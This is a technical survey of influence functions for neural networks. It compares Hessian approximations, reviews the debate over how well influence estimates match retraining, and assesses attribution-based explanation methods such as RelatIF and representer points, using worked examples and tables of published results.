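Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, measured how much accuracy is lost at each stage of approximation from the exact Hessian to K-FAC. They trained small networks on 1,617 images of digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, so that they could compute every version of the matrix. To measure the error of an approximate inverse, they applied it to a training gradient, multiplied the result by the true Hessian, and compared the product with the original gradient. They also retrained about 5,000 networks per setting on random halves of the data, to see how well the influence estimates from each version ranked the outcomes.

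For networks with eight layers, the total loss from the exact Hessian to K-FAC divides up as follows.

| What the stage discards | Share of matrix error, 10 epochs | 1,000 epochs | Share of lost agreement with retraining, 10 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature of the network (Hessian to Gauss–Newton) | 4% | 0% | 72% | 5% |
| Interactions between layers | 7% | 8% | 13% | 47% |
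| Exact directions within a layer (to EK-FAC) | 30% | 51% | −2% | 9% |
| Measured curvature along those directions (to K-FAC) | 60% | 41% | 18% | 39% |

Early in training, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix causes little of the matrix error but most of the lost agreement in the influence scores. Later in training, this replacement hardly matters, and ignoring the interactions between layers does the most damage. The size of the matrix error is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the scores.

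Hong and colleagues conclude that K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues account for most of the matrix error and most of the loss of influence quality. Their results support the first claim in most settings. In their experiments on depth and training time, however, the wrong eigenvalues never account for more than 46% of the loss of influence quality. The differences between methods also narrow as training converges, so the shares at 1,000 epochs are percentages of a smaller loss.

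Nobody can compute the exact Hessian of a large language model, so comparisons on these models cover only methods that need less compute. On GPT-2, Quirke and colleagues found that EK-FAC predicted the results of retraining somewhat better than TrackStar, with rank correlations of 0.26 and 0.18 respectively. Heo and colleagues found EK-FAC the most accurate of the methods they tested that scale to billions of parameters. But Sindlinger and colleagues used plain K-FAC on projected gradients because EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction did not clearly improve their results.

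Estimating the curvature does not always improve results. Kachler and colleagues tested methods for finding 66 toxic examples among 10,000 conversations, using a model with a billion parameters. Gradient similarity, which uses no curvature estimate, took 23 minutes and scored 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect. DataInf, which approximates the inverse Hessian for a small set of added weights, took 84 minutes and scored 0.15. On a second task, finding the training sentences that state a given fact, the two methods retrieved nearly the same share.

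## What the estimate means for a real neural network

Neural networks rarely reach the minimum that the influence formula assumes. People stop training early, when the loss is still flat in many directions and curves downwards in some. A more accurate Hessian doesn't fix this, because it only brings the calculation closer to a formula whose assumptions don't hold. Researchers check whether the scores are still informative by comparing them with the results of actual retraining, but they disagree about how to interpret the comparison.

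### The original tests

After finding a close match on logistic regression, Koh and Liang tried a harder case, a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters trained on a tenth of MNIST for 500,000 steps. Training had not converged, since another 500,000 steps lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The Hessian was also not positive definite.

Along a direction of negative curvature, the weights sit near the top of a ridge instead of the bottom of a valley. The inverse Hessian then reverses the sign of the estimate in that direction, as if removing an example moved the weights to fit that example better. Koh and Liang avoid this by replacing the loss with a quadratic around the weights $\tilde\theta$ where training stopped:

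$$\tilde L(z,\theta) = L(z,\tilde\theta) + \nabla L(z,\tilde\theta)^{\top}(\theta-\tilde\theta) + \tfrac12(\theta-\tilde\theta)^{\top}(H+\lambda I)(\theta-\tilde\theta).$$

Damping adds a constant $\lambda$ to every curvature. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the value in this experiment, a curvature of −0.005 becomes 0.005, a curvature of 0.001 becomes 0.011, and a curvature of 1 becomes 1.01. This barely changes the estimated shift in strongly curved directions, but makes it eleven times smaller where the curvature was 0.001. The constant must be larger than the absolute value of the most negative curvature, and how much larger is a matter of judgement.

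For each of the 100 training images with the most influence on a test image, Koh and Liang then trained the network for 30,000 more steps without that image. The predicted and actual changes in test loss had a Pearson correlation of 0.86, where 1 means that plotting one against the other gives points exactly on a rising straight line.

They also tested a loss with a corner. A support vector machine uses the hinge loss $\max(0, 1-s)$, where $s$ measures how far an example lies on the correct side of the boundary. The loss consists of two straight pieces, so its second derivative is zero wherever it exists, and only the regularisation contributes curvature. On the task of telling 1s from 7s, the formula greatly overestimated the effect of removing an image. Koh and Liang kept the trained weights but computed influence with a rounded version of the loss,

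$$t\,\log\!\big(1+e^{(1-s)/t}\big),$$

which approaches the hinge as $t$ goes to zero. With $t = 0.001$, the correlation with retraining on the original hinge loss was 0.95, and with $t = 0.1$ it was still 0.91. The result is relevant to networks because ReLU, a very common component, has the same kind of corner.

Several conditions in the network experiment favoured the estimate. The network was tiny and used smooth activation functions, and the small training set gave each image more weight. The test covered only images with large estimated effects. Retraining started from the trained weights, so the network was likely to stay near the solution that the formula describes.

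Using a Pearson correlation also helped. When training is unfinished, the leftover gradient pushes the weights in roughly the same way whichever image is removed. The extra 30,000 steps therefore change all 100 test losses by a similar amount, and adding the same constant to every value doesn't affect a correlation. Multiplying every value by a positive constant doesn't affect it either, so the 0.86 doesn't show whether the estimates were the right size.

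### The fragility dispute

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested a wider range of networks. They began with Iris, a data set of 150 flowers, because the networks were small enough for them to compute the Hessian exactly. They measured how well the estimates agreed with retraining mainly by the Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the values.

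A network with one hidden layer of five units reached a correlation of 0.97 when trained with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered it. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian grew with depth, and Basu and colleagues suggest that strong curvature makes the formula's local approximation less accurate.

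They then tested image classifiers. For each test image, they removed the 40 training images with the largest estimated influence, one at a time, and continued training from the trained weights. The table gives the Spearman correlations for some of the networks, all trained with weight decay except those in the last column.

| Network | MNIST, test image with the highest loss | MNIST, test image with median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss, no weight decay |
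|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN (2,600 parameters) | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet (44,000 parameters) | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The estimates for the small network agree with Koh and Liang's result, but those for the larger networks are mostly much worse. Weight decay helps less consistently than the Iris experiment suggests, since the estimates for two of the CIFAR-10 networks were better without it. Even for the small network on MNIST, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 between test images. It also dropped sharply when Basu and colleagues removed training images from the 30th percentile of influence instead of the top.

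On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15. But the retraining itself was unreliable. When Basu and colleagues continued training for two epochs with no image removed, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on another rose by 0.066. Changes of this size can easily hide the effect of removing a single image.

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found that width and depth had no significant effect on the accuracy of the estimates, even though the largest eigenvalue again grew with the size of the network. They attribute the earlier result to a lack of repetition and statistical testing.

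That reply is weaker than it looks, because Epifano and colleagues retrained only the top layer and computed influence only for that layer's weights. This amounts to fitting a logistic regression to fixed features, which is a convex problem whatever the depth of the network. Their experiment therefore provides little evidence about retraining a whole network. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they also found that accuracy fell steeply as the number of parameters grew.

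Their criticism of the test procedure is more persuasive. They show two experiments with the same Spearman correlation, about 0.85, even though the estimates follow the actual changes closely apart from scale in one and deviate widely in the other. They also tracked the test loss during retraining. It settled smoothly on Iris but jumped on MNIST, which suggests that the network left the minimum whose curvature the formula uses. They conclude that low correlations are not evidence that influence scores are wrong, because the retraining may be the cause.

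### Five sources of mismatch

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) measured how much each departure from the theory contributes. They start from retraining without the example and move in five steps to the number the software computes.

The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from the original random weights and retraining from the trained ones. For a network, the two runs can end at different minima.

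The proximity gap comes from damping. Adding $\lambda I$ to the Hessian has the same effect as adding the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$ to the retraining objective, where $\theta^s$ are the trained weights. This penalty pulls the weights toward $\theta^s$ during retraining, and ordinary retraining doesn't include it.

The non-convergence gap arises when training was stopped early. Retraining without an example then also trains the network for longer, so much of the change may come from the extra training.

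The remaining two are ordinary errors. Linearisation error comes from approximating the effect of a finite removal with a straight line, and solver error comes from computing the inverse-Hessian-vector product inexactly.

Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, and measured each component by the average distance between the networks' outputs on the training set. The scales differ between tasks, so the numbers below can be compared only within a column.

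| Source of mismatch | Two-layer network, clothing images | LeNet, MNIST | Small transformer, news text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | 2.97 | 7.43 | 57.9 |
| Proximity gap | 0.39 | 5.39 | 30.8 |
| Non-convergence gap | 0.41 | 3.75 | 61.7 |
| Linearisation error | 0.00 | 0.00 | 5.0 |
| Solver error | 0.01 | 0.00 | 3.3 |

For regularised logistic regression, all five were zero to three decimal places. For the networks, nearly all of the mismatch came from the three gaps, so a better solver would hardly have improved the agreement with retraining.

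More weight decay reduced all the components, and longer training reduced the non-convergence gap. Wider networks had less linearisation error, and depth had no strong effect, in contrast to what Basu and colleagues found. More damping made the solver and the linear approximation more accurate but widened the proximity gap, so choosing $\lambda$ to make the calculation stable also changes what it estimates.

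### The proximal Bregman response function

If damped influence is a poor estimate of retraining, what does it estimate well? Bae and colleagues define a different target, the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. For the removal of example $z$, it is the set of weights that minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,f_{\theta^s}(x_i)\big)\;-\;\frac1n L(z,\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2,$$

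where $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's output for training input $x_i$. The function $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, which takes the loss as a function of the output and subtracts its straight-line approximation at the current output $u^s$:

$$D_i(u,u^s) = L(u,y_i) - L(u^s,y_i) - \nabla_u L(u^s,y_i)^{\top}(u-u^s).$$

For a loss of half the squared error, this equals $\frac12(u-u^s)^2$, which does not depend on the label $y_i$. For the usual classification loss, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current predicted probabilities and the new ones. In both cases, the first term amounts to training on the same inputs with the network's current predictions as the labels.

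So the PBRF makes the network fit $z$ worse while keeping its weights and its predictions on the training inputs close to their current values, even where those predictions are wrong. It describes how the model would change if one undid its fit to this example and disturbed everything else as little as possible.

Without the middle term, the trained weights minimise this objective exactly, whether or not training had finished, because both penalties are zero there. One can therefore apply the usual derivation. The penalty on the outputs has zero slope at $\theta^s$, so the curvature of the network drops out and only the Gauss–Newton matrix $G$ remains. The estimated shift is

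$$\frac1n\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^s),$$

which is the damped influence estimate. Both the damping and the use of $G$ in place of the Hessian, which look like compromises if the target is retraining, follow directly from this objective.

The ten incomes from the start show the difference. Nine people earn 30,000 and one earns 130,000. The model is a single number fitted by squared error, so training should end at the average, 40,000. Suppose training stopped at 35,000 and we use no damping.

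| Person removed | Continued training without them | The same, minus continued training on everyone | PBRF | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High earner | −5,000 | −10,000 | −10,556 | −9,500 |
| Any other | +6,111 | +1,111 | +556 | +500 |

Each ordinary earner matters more than the high earner when influence is measured by continued training. But 5,000 of the 6,111 comes from finishing the training, which would have happened with everyone included. The PBRF and the influence estimate leave out this 5,000. They also give an ordinary earner only about half the effect that person would have in a finished model, because the unfinished model's prediction of 35,000 is closer to that person's income than the finished model's prediction would be.

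Bae and colleagues ran the equivalent comparison for networks. They used influence functions to estimate the test losses after 20 random removals from a tenth of MNIST. The table shows Pearson correlations.

| Network | Retraining from the original random weights | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
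| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 removals, correlations can easily be off by 0.2 or more, so the differences within the first two columns mean little. The contrast with the last column is far too large to be chance. The rank correlations with the PBRF vary more, from 0.52 for LeNet to 0.99 for AlexNet.

These low correlations with retraining don't contradict Koh and Liang's 0.86. Bae and colleagues removed random examples, most of which have small effects, while Koh and Liang removed the 100 most influential ones. Bae and colleagues also continued training twice, once with the example and once without it, and took the difference between the results. On four data sets, this raised the Pearson correlation with influence from 0.05–0.44 to 0.52–0.92. Much of the apparent failure therefore came from counting the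 effect of extra training as an effect of removing the example.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) rather than the effect of retraining, and so are not fragile. They also conclude that most uses don't depend on exact retraining. This is convincing for finding wrong labels. When they randomised a tenth of the labels in a small MNIST training set, both the PBRF and influence scores helped to find the errors.

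As an explanation, a high influence score supports the claim that undoing the present filter's fit to this email would move the bank's note towards the inbox. That is weaker than claiming that the filter would have delivered the note if it had been trained without the email, because the filter might then have learned the same thing from another email.

### Random variation between training runs

Retraining is also a noisy standard. Training a network twice on the same data gives different weights, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. Removing one example from a large training set of $n$ examples has an effect roughly proportional to $1/n$, but the variation between runs doesn't shrink in the same way.

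Suppose the loss on a test email varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, and removing one training email raises the loss by 0.001 on average. It would take about 800 runs with that training email and 800 without it for the measured difference to typically be twice its standard error.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured this noise for every pair of a training and a test image in two small data sets, one with 150 training images of three digits and the other with 500 training images from CIFAR-10. They collected 50 versions of a small network with and without each training image, using the last five checkpoints from each of ten runs, and tested whether the average effect of removal differed from zero. The table shows the average p-value over all pairs. A low value means the effect stands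 out from the noise.

| What varied between runs | Three digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.331 | 0.692 |
| Order of the examples | 0.025 | 0.487 |

Pure noise should give an average p-value of 0.5 in a well-calibrated test, so a value of 0.692 suggests that the test is too cautious. The p-values are more useful for comparing settings than as exact measures of reliability. By that comparison, the initial weights matter more than the order of the examples. Larger models are noisier, and the average p-value for a vision transformer on the three digits was 0.786 even with fixed initial weights.

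In most of the experiments, Nguyen and colleagues did find some training images with a consistent effect on some test images, although such pairs were rare. They recommend trusting attribution scores only for these pairs, but finding the pairs requires the repeated training that influence functions were meant to avoid.

They also averaged the influence scores over runs. On the three digits, these averages did not correlate with the average effects of removal. The averages correlated much better with the effect of one additional training step on the example, which is also a small change to an already trained model. This agrees with Bae and colleagues' account. The similarity between gradients scaled to unit length was far more stable across runs than the effect of removal, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that a stable explanation can still be wrong.

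Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Mlodozeniec and colleagues for the same objection, that leave-one-out effects are highly sensitive to random variation in retraining. If so, no method can closely match a single retrained model, and a low correlation with one is weak evidence about the method's quality. A better target is the average over many runs, or the outcome of one particular run with all its random choices fixed.

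### Removing groups of examples

Removing many examples at once can also produce a measurable effect. Basu and colleagues recommend this for data sets as large as ImageNet. Many practical questions are also about groups of examples, such as how all the emails labelled by one careless worker affected the spam filter.

The influence estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members, so it leaves out how they interact. In the regression with three points, suppose again that the training set holds 100 copies of each example. The estimate for removing one copy of A is accurate to within 1%. For removing all 100 copies, the estimated fall in the prediction at (1, 0) is 2/9, but the actual fall is 2/3. The estimate is too small because each removal makes the remaining copies matter more.

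The high rank correlations in Koh and colleagues' experiments showed that this error affects the order of the estimates much less than their size. A reliable order is enough for some comparisons. One of their case studies used a data set in which hand-written rules had labelled sentences about chemicals and diseases. A rule's influence correlated with the number of sentences it had labelled but not with its average accuracy, so Koh and colleagues suggest that people who write such rules should concentrate on coverage.

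For networks, there is less reason to expect the estimate to be accurate for large groups. Bae and colleagues found that the linearisation error rose sharply as they removed a larger share of the data, and the warm-start gap grew too. Removing a group makes the signal larger relative to the noise but moves the model further from the point where the formula is accurate.

The standard test for methods that score data for networks is based on groups. To compute the linear datamodelling score, one trains models on many random subsets $S_1, S_2, \dots$ of the training data, often halves, and records the output of interest for each. The method being tested gives every example $i$ a score $s_i$, its estimated contribution to that output. The linear datamodelling score is the Spearman correlation, across the subsets, between

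$$\sum_{i\in S_j} s_i \qquad\text{and the actual output of the model trained on } S_j,$$

and one usually averages it over several test examples. Hong and colleagues' comparison of Hessian approximations was a test of this kind. Training several models on each subset and averaging their outputs reduces the noise.

The linear datamodelling score measures only whether the predictions are in the right order. For the average of the ten incomes, the high earner's contribution is 9,000 and everyone else's is −1,000. The predicted change is therefore +5,000 for any half of the group that includes the high earner and −5,000 for any other half. The actual averages of those halves are 50,000 and 30,000, which differ from the full group's average of 40,000 by +10,000 and −10,000. The score is a perfect 1, although every prediction is half the actual change.

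### Differentiating through the training run

Instead of assuming that training reached a minimum, one can follow the training run itself. In gradient descent each step subtracts the gradient of a batch, multiplied by a learning rate $\eta_t$. Leaving example $z$ out of the batch at step $s$ changes the weights by a small amount in the direction of its gradient. Every later step then changes this shift, because the gradients are now slightly different. To first order, step $t$ multiplies the shift by $I-\eta_t H_t$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian on that step's batch. The effect on the test loss after $T$ steps is, up to a factor for the batch size,

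$$\eta_s\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_T)^{\top}\Big[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_t H_t)\Big]\nabla L(z,\theta_s).$$

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, a shift shrinks by 10% at each step, and only 0.5% of it is left after 50 steps. In a flat direction, the shift stays the same. With a curvature of −1, it grows more than a hundredfold over the same 50 steps. This calculation doesn't require a minimum or an invertible Hessian, and its result depends on when the model saw the example, which ordinary influence functions don't account for.

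If the curvature and the example's gradient stay constant and the example takes part in every step with weight $1/n$, the contributions add up to

$$\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{k\ge 0}(I-\eta H)^k\,\nabla L(z) = \frac1n H^{-1}\nabla L(z),$$

provided the series converges. This is the geometric series behind the stochastic recursion in the previous section. The influence function is therefore what remains of this calculation after a long period of training close to one minimum.

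Following every training step takes a lot of computation and storage. SOURCE, which Bae, Lin, Lorraine and Grosse introduced in 2024, divides the training run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each. They report that it predicted the results of retraining better than earlier methods, especially for models that had not converged or were trained in several stages.

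MAGIC, by Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), keeps every training step and computes the exact derivative by automatic differentiation backwards through the whole run. They describe its attributions as near-optimal. The attributions are still linear estimates, so they can be inaccurate when a large amount of training data is removed. Sindlinger and colleagues left both methods out of their comparison because neither scales well to many test examples.

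Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, studied where such methods go wrong. They analysed SGD-influence, which uses the product formula above, but not SOURCE or MAGIC. They defined the true value as the result of repeating the run with the example left out of one training step and everything else unchanged. This avoids most of the random variation between runs, but it measures the example's effect in only one particular run. It also differs from removing the example altogether if training uses each example several times.

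The largest error that Deng and colleagues could correct came from the optimiser. The formula assumes plain gradient descent, but most modern networks are trained with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales each parameter's step. They derived a version of the formula for AdamW and compared the two versions by the Spearman correlation between their estimates and the true values.

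| Model and task | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, further training on Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), fine-tuning | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
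| | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Accounting for the correct optimiser always improves the estimate, but on MNIST the learning rate matters at least as much. At 0.001, an ordinary setting for AdamW, even the corrected formula ranks the examples poorly. The formula treats a curved change as straight at each step, which introduces a small error. Larger steps produce larger errors, and the errors add up over the rest of the run. The estimates are therefore most accurate for examples seen shortly before training ends. Near the end of the MNIST runs, the corrected formula ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested.

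Deng and colleagues also derived a way to use the original run to estimate the size of the error in each example's score, without retraining. On the two MNIST networks, the Spearman correlation between the estimated and actual errors was between 0.83 and 0.89, so the estimate can indicate which scores to distrust.

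## Explaining one prediction by its training examples

Influence functions can explain a single prediction by scoring every training example for its effect on that prediction. The explanation shows the examples at both ends of the ranking. For the bank's note that the spam filter misjudged, these are the most helpful and the most harmful training emails. A reader will look at perhaps ten of the 10,000 emails, so their order matters a great deal.

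The ranking of training examples from helpful to harmful depends on the label used in the test loss. Koh and Liang use the correct label. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, use the label that the model predicted, because they want to know why it gave that answer, right or wrong. Both labels give the same ranking when the prediction is correct. When a two-class logistic regression makes an error, they give opposite rankings, so a training email that is harmful for the bank's note under the correct label supports the filter's prediction of spam.

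### Two models that agree for different reasons

Koh and Liang used such lists to compare two classifiers trained on 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish. One was Inception v3, a pretrained network in which they trained only the top layer. The other was a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, which measures the similarity of two images by the distance between their pixel values. They chose a test photograph of a fish that both models classified correctly.

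For the support vector machine, influence decreased with pixel distance, and training images far from the test image had almost none. Among the close ones, the fish were mostly helpful and the dogs mostly harmful. For the network, influence was much less closely related to pixel distance. Its two most helpful images shared the distinctive look of the clownfish in the test photograph, while the support vector machine's two most helpful images matched it only superficially. Both fish and dogs could be helpful or harmful for the network, and some of the most helpful images were dogs.

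A training image of a dog can help a model recognise a fish, and a training 7 can make a test 7 harder to recognise, because the similarity $x_{\text{test}}^{\top}H^{-1}x$ can be negative. The formula applies to the network because, with only its top layer trained, it is a logistic regression on fixed features. When the two labels differ, a training example with negative similarity is helpful. Training on such a dog lowers the dog's own fish score, and the same change of weights raises the fish score of the test image. The other model uses an RBF kernel, which gives every pair of images a positive similarity. This is probably why the labels mostly determined the sign of a training image's influence in that model.

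Test accuracy alone would not have shown this difference, but the comparison is based on one test image and a person's impression of a few photographs.

### Finding mislabelled emails

A training example also has an influence on its own loss. The estimated rise in an example's loss when one removes it from the training set is, up to the factor $1/n$, its self-influence $g^{\top}H^{-1}g$, where $g$ is its loss gradient. In logistic regression this equals

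$$(\text{training error})^2 \cdot x^{\top}H^{-1}x.$$

Koh and Liang used self-influence to look for wrong labels. They took 4,147 emails from the Enron1 spam collection, flipped a random 10% of the labels, and trained a logistic regression on word counts. They then simulated a reviewer who checks emails in a given order and corrects each wrong label. Over 40 repetitions, the reviewer needed fewer checks to repair the data when the emails were ordered by self-influence than when they were ordered by training loss or at random.

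The second factor in the formula suggests why self-influence does better than the loss. Suppose the filter gives one mislabelled email's label a probability of 10%, so the training error is 0.9, and the second factor, $x^{\top}H^{-1}x$, is 2. Another mislabelled email contains rare words that the filter has partly learned to associate with the wrong label, so its error is 0.5, but its second factor is 20. The second email has the higher self-influence, 5 against 1.6, even though its loss is lower, 0.7 against 2.3. The same factor also raises the score of correctly labelled emails with unusual words, so a person still has to check the emails.

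### The same examples head many lists

What makes influence good at finding wrong labels makes it awkward as an explanation. Write $\tilde g = H^{-1/2}g$ for a gradient in the rescaled coordinates in which influence is an ordinary dot product. The score of training example $i$ is then

$$\lVert\tilde g_{\text{test}}\rVert\,\lVert\tilde g_i\rVert\,\cos(\tilde g_{\text{test}},\tilde g_i).$$

The first factor is the same for every training example in the list. The second is the square root of the training example's self-influence and does not depend on the test example. If the second factor is large enough, the training example ranks near the top of almost any list. The table shows this with invented numbers for two test emails, P and Q, whose gradients have length 1.

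| Training email | Length $\lVert\tilde g_i\rVert$ | Cosine with P | Cosine with Q | Score for P | Score for Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy of P | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.090 | 0.005 |
| Near-copy of Q | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.005 | 0.090 |
| Unrelated, mislabelled | 3 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.300 | 0.240 |

In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021) trained the language model BERT to judge whether sentences from film reviews are positive or negative. They then used each of the 6,920 training sentences as a test input and checked whether it came first in its own list of influential training examples. With influence functions, only about one sentence (0.01%) did. A few sentences with very large gradients came first for all the others.

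The scores may still be correct. The mislabelled email in the table may affect P more than P's near-copy does, because the filter already fits the near-copy well. But someone who gets the same outliers for two different predictions learns about the model in general and very little about either prediction.

### Relative influence

Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, separate an example's effect on one prediction from its effect on the model as a whole. They look for the training example that could change the test loss most while the change to the model stays within a fixed limit.

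Giving example $i$ extra weight $\varepsilon$ shifts the parameters by $-\varepsilon H^{-1}g_i$. If the shift may be no longer than $\delta$, the largest allowed weight is $\delta/\lVert H^{-1}g_i\rVert$. The greatest possible effect on the test loss is then proportional to the size of

$$\frac{g_{\text{test}}^{\top}H^{-1}g_i}{\lVert H^{-1}g_i\rVert}.$$

A second version limits the typical change in loss across the data instead of the distance the parameters move. The loss on example $j$ changes by $-\varepsilon\,g_j^{\top}H^{-1}g_i$. If the average of $g_jg_j^{\top}$ equals the Hessian, which is roughly true when the model's probabilities are accurate, the mean squared change is $\varepsilon^2 g_i^{\top}H^{-1}g_i$ and the score becomes

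$$\frac{g_{\text{test}}^{\top}H^{-1}g_i}{\sqrt{g_i^{\top}H^{-1}g_i}} = \lVert\tilde g_{\text{test}}\rVert\,\cos(\tilde g_{\text{test}},\tilde g_i).$$

This removes the length of the training gradient and leaves the cosine. In the table, the near-copy of P now ranks first for P with a score of 0.90, and the mislabelled email's score drops to 0.10. In Pezeshkpour and colleagues' experiment, relative influence ranked the training sentence first in its own list 95.8% of the time, and the plain cosine between loss gradients, without a Hessian, did so 95.9% of the time.

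Any cosine passes this test, because every vector has a cosine of 1 with itself and no cosine can exceed 1. In logistic regression, the correction also discards the size of the training error, as the plain cosine does. A high relative score therefore means that the email's effect, whatever its size, is unusually concentrated on this prediction. Removing the email may still change the prediction very little.

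A list of typical examples can still be repetitive. Ten near-copies of one email may fill it and hide a different kind of email with slightly less influence. Bhatt, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *DIVINE*, choose the examples as a set $S$ that maximises

$$\sum_{i\in S} I_i + \gamma\,R(S),$$

where $I_i$ is an example's influence, $R(S)$ is lower when members of the set resemble each other, and $\gamma$ sets the balance. They add examples one at a time, each time taking the one that improves the total most. This doesn't exclude outliers, as long as they are different outliers. In their user studies, people who saw the more diverse sets predicted the model's behaviour more accurately than people who saw lists from earlier methods.

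### Representer points and class-level lists

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, divide the prediction itself among the training examples. Their method uses only the last layer, which multiplies a vector of features $f$ by a weight matrix $\Theta_1$ to get a score for each class. Suppose the training objective includes a penalty $\lambda\lVert\Theta_1\rVert^2$ and training has reached a point where the gradient is zero. Setting the gradient for $\Theta_1$ to zero and solving for $\Theta_1$ expresses the weights as a sum over training examples. The score of class $j$ for a test input is then exactly

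$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_{ij}\,f_i^{\top}f_{\text{test}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{y_{ij}-p_{ij}}{2\lambda n}.$$

This form applies to the usual classification loss, where $y_{ij}$ is 1 if example $i$ belongs to class $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $p_{ij}$ is the predicted probability. Examples with a positive term are excitatory for the class, and examples with a negative term are inhibitory.

The inhibitory examples can suggest why a network made a mistake. One network labelled an antelope as a deer. Some of the most inhibitory training images for that prediction showed an antelope with another animal but were labelled as the other animal. Yeh and colleagues infer that such images trained the network not to predict "antelope" when a small antelope appears beside something large.

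But an example's share of a prediction doesn't measure how much the prediction would change if the example were removed. Suppose the training set consists of two identical examples with a feature of 1 and a target of 1, the loss is half the squared error, and $\lambda = 0.01$. The model predicts 0.98, and each copy has a representer value of 0.49. If we delete one copy and retrain on the other, the average loss is the same function as before, so the prediction is still 0.98, even though the deleted copy accounted for half of it.

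Most trained networks don't meet the method's conditions, so Yeh and colleagues first fit a new last layer, with the required penalty, to reproduce the original network's outputs. This takes less than a minute for a standard image network, and the new outputs match the old ones almost perfectly. However, the calculation then uses the network's own predictions instead of the recorded labels, so $\alpha$ measures how much the new layer's output differs from the original network's on each example.

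In *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021) found two practical problems with this procedure. The top examples for one test image changed with the strength of the penalty, which the user chooses. The method also returned the same three training images, in the same order, for four different test images that a network had assigned to the same class.

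The second problem follows from the formula. A good classifier gives images of the same class nearly the same last-layer features. Replacing one test image with another of its class therefore barely changes the products $f_i^{\top}f_{\text{test}}$, and the size of $\alpha_{ij}f_i$ determines the order of the training examples. The list explains how the network represents the class, which may be useful, but it explains almost nothing about the individual image. Sui and colleagues included an inverse Hessian in the weights $\alpha_{ij}$, which brings the score close to an influence function for the last layer. Their corrected method gave different lists for the four images.

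A method can be good at finding wrong labels and still give the same explanation for every member of a class, so testing how well it finds them doesn't reveal this defect. When Yeh and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a car-versus-horse classification task, representer values found about as many of the flipped labels as influence functions did. In Sui and colleagues' tests, the corrected method did at most 3% better than the original.

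### Minimal requirements and simple retrieval

*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) proposes three tests for methods that explain a prediction by showing a similar training example. The first replaces the trained network with one whose weights are random. If the method ranks the training examples in much the same order, its ranking can't depend much on what the network learned. The second test checks whether the top-ranked example belongs to the predicted class. The third merges the original classes into broader ones, trains a network on those, and checks whether the top-ranked example comes from the test input's original class.

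Distances between raw inputs fail the first test because they don't use the network. Two measures based on internal representations also failed it, with rank correlations above 0.7 between trained and random networks on some data sets. Only the cosine between loss gradients did consistently well, and Hanawa and colleagues recommend it.

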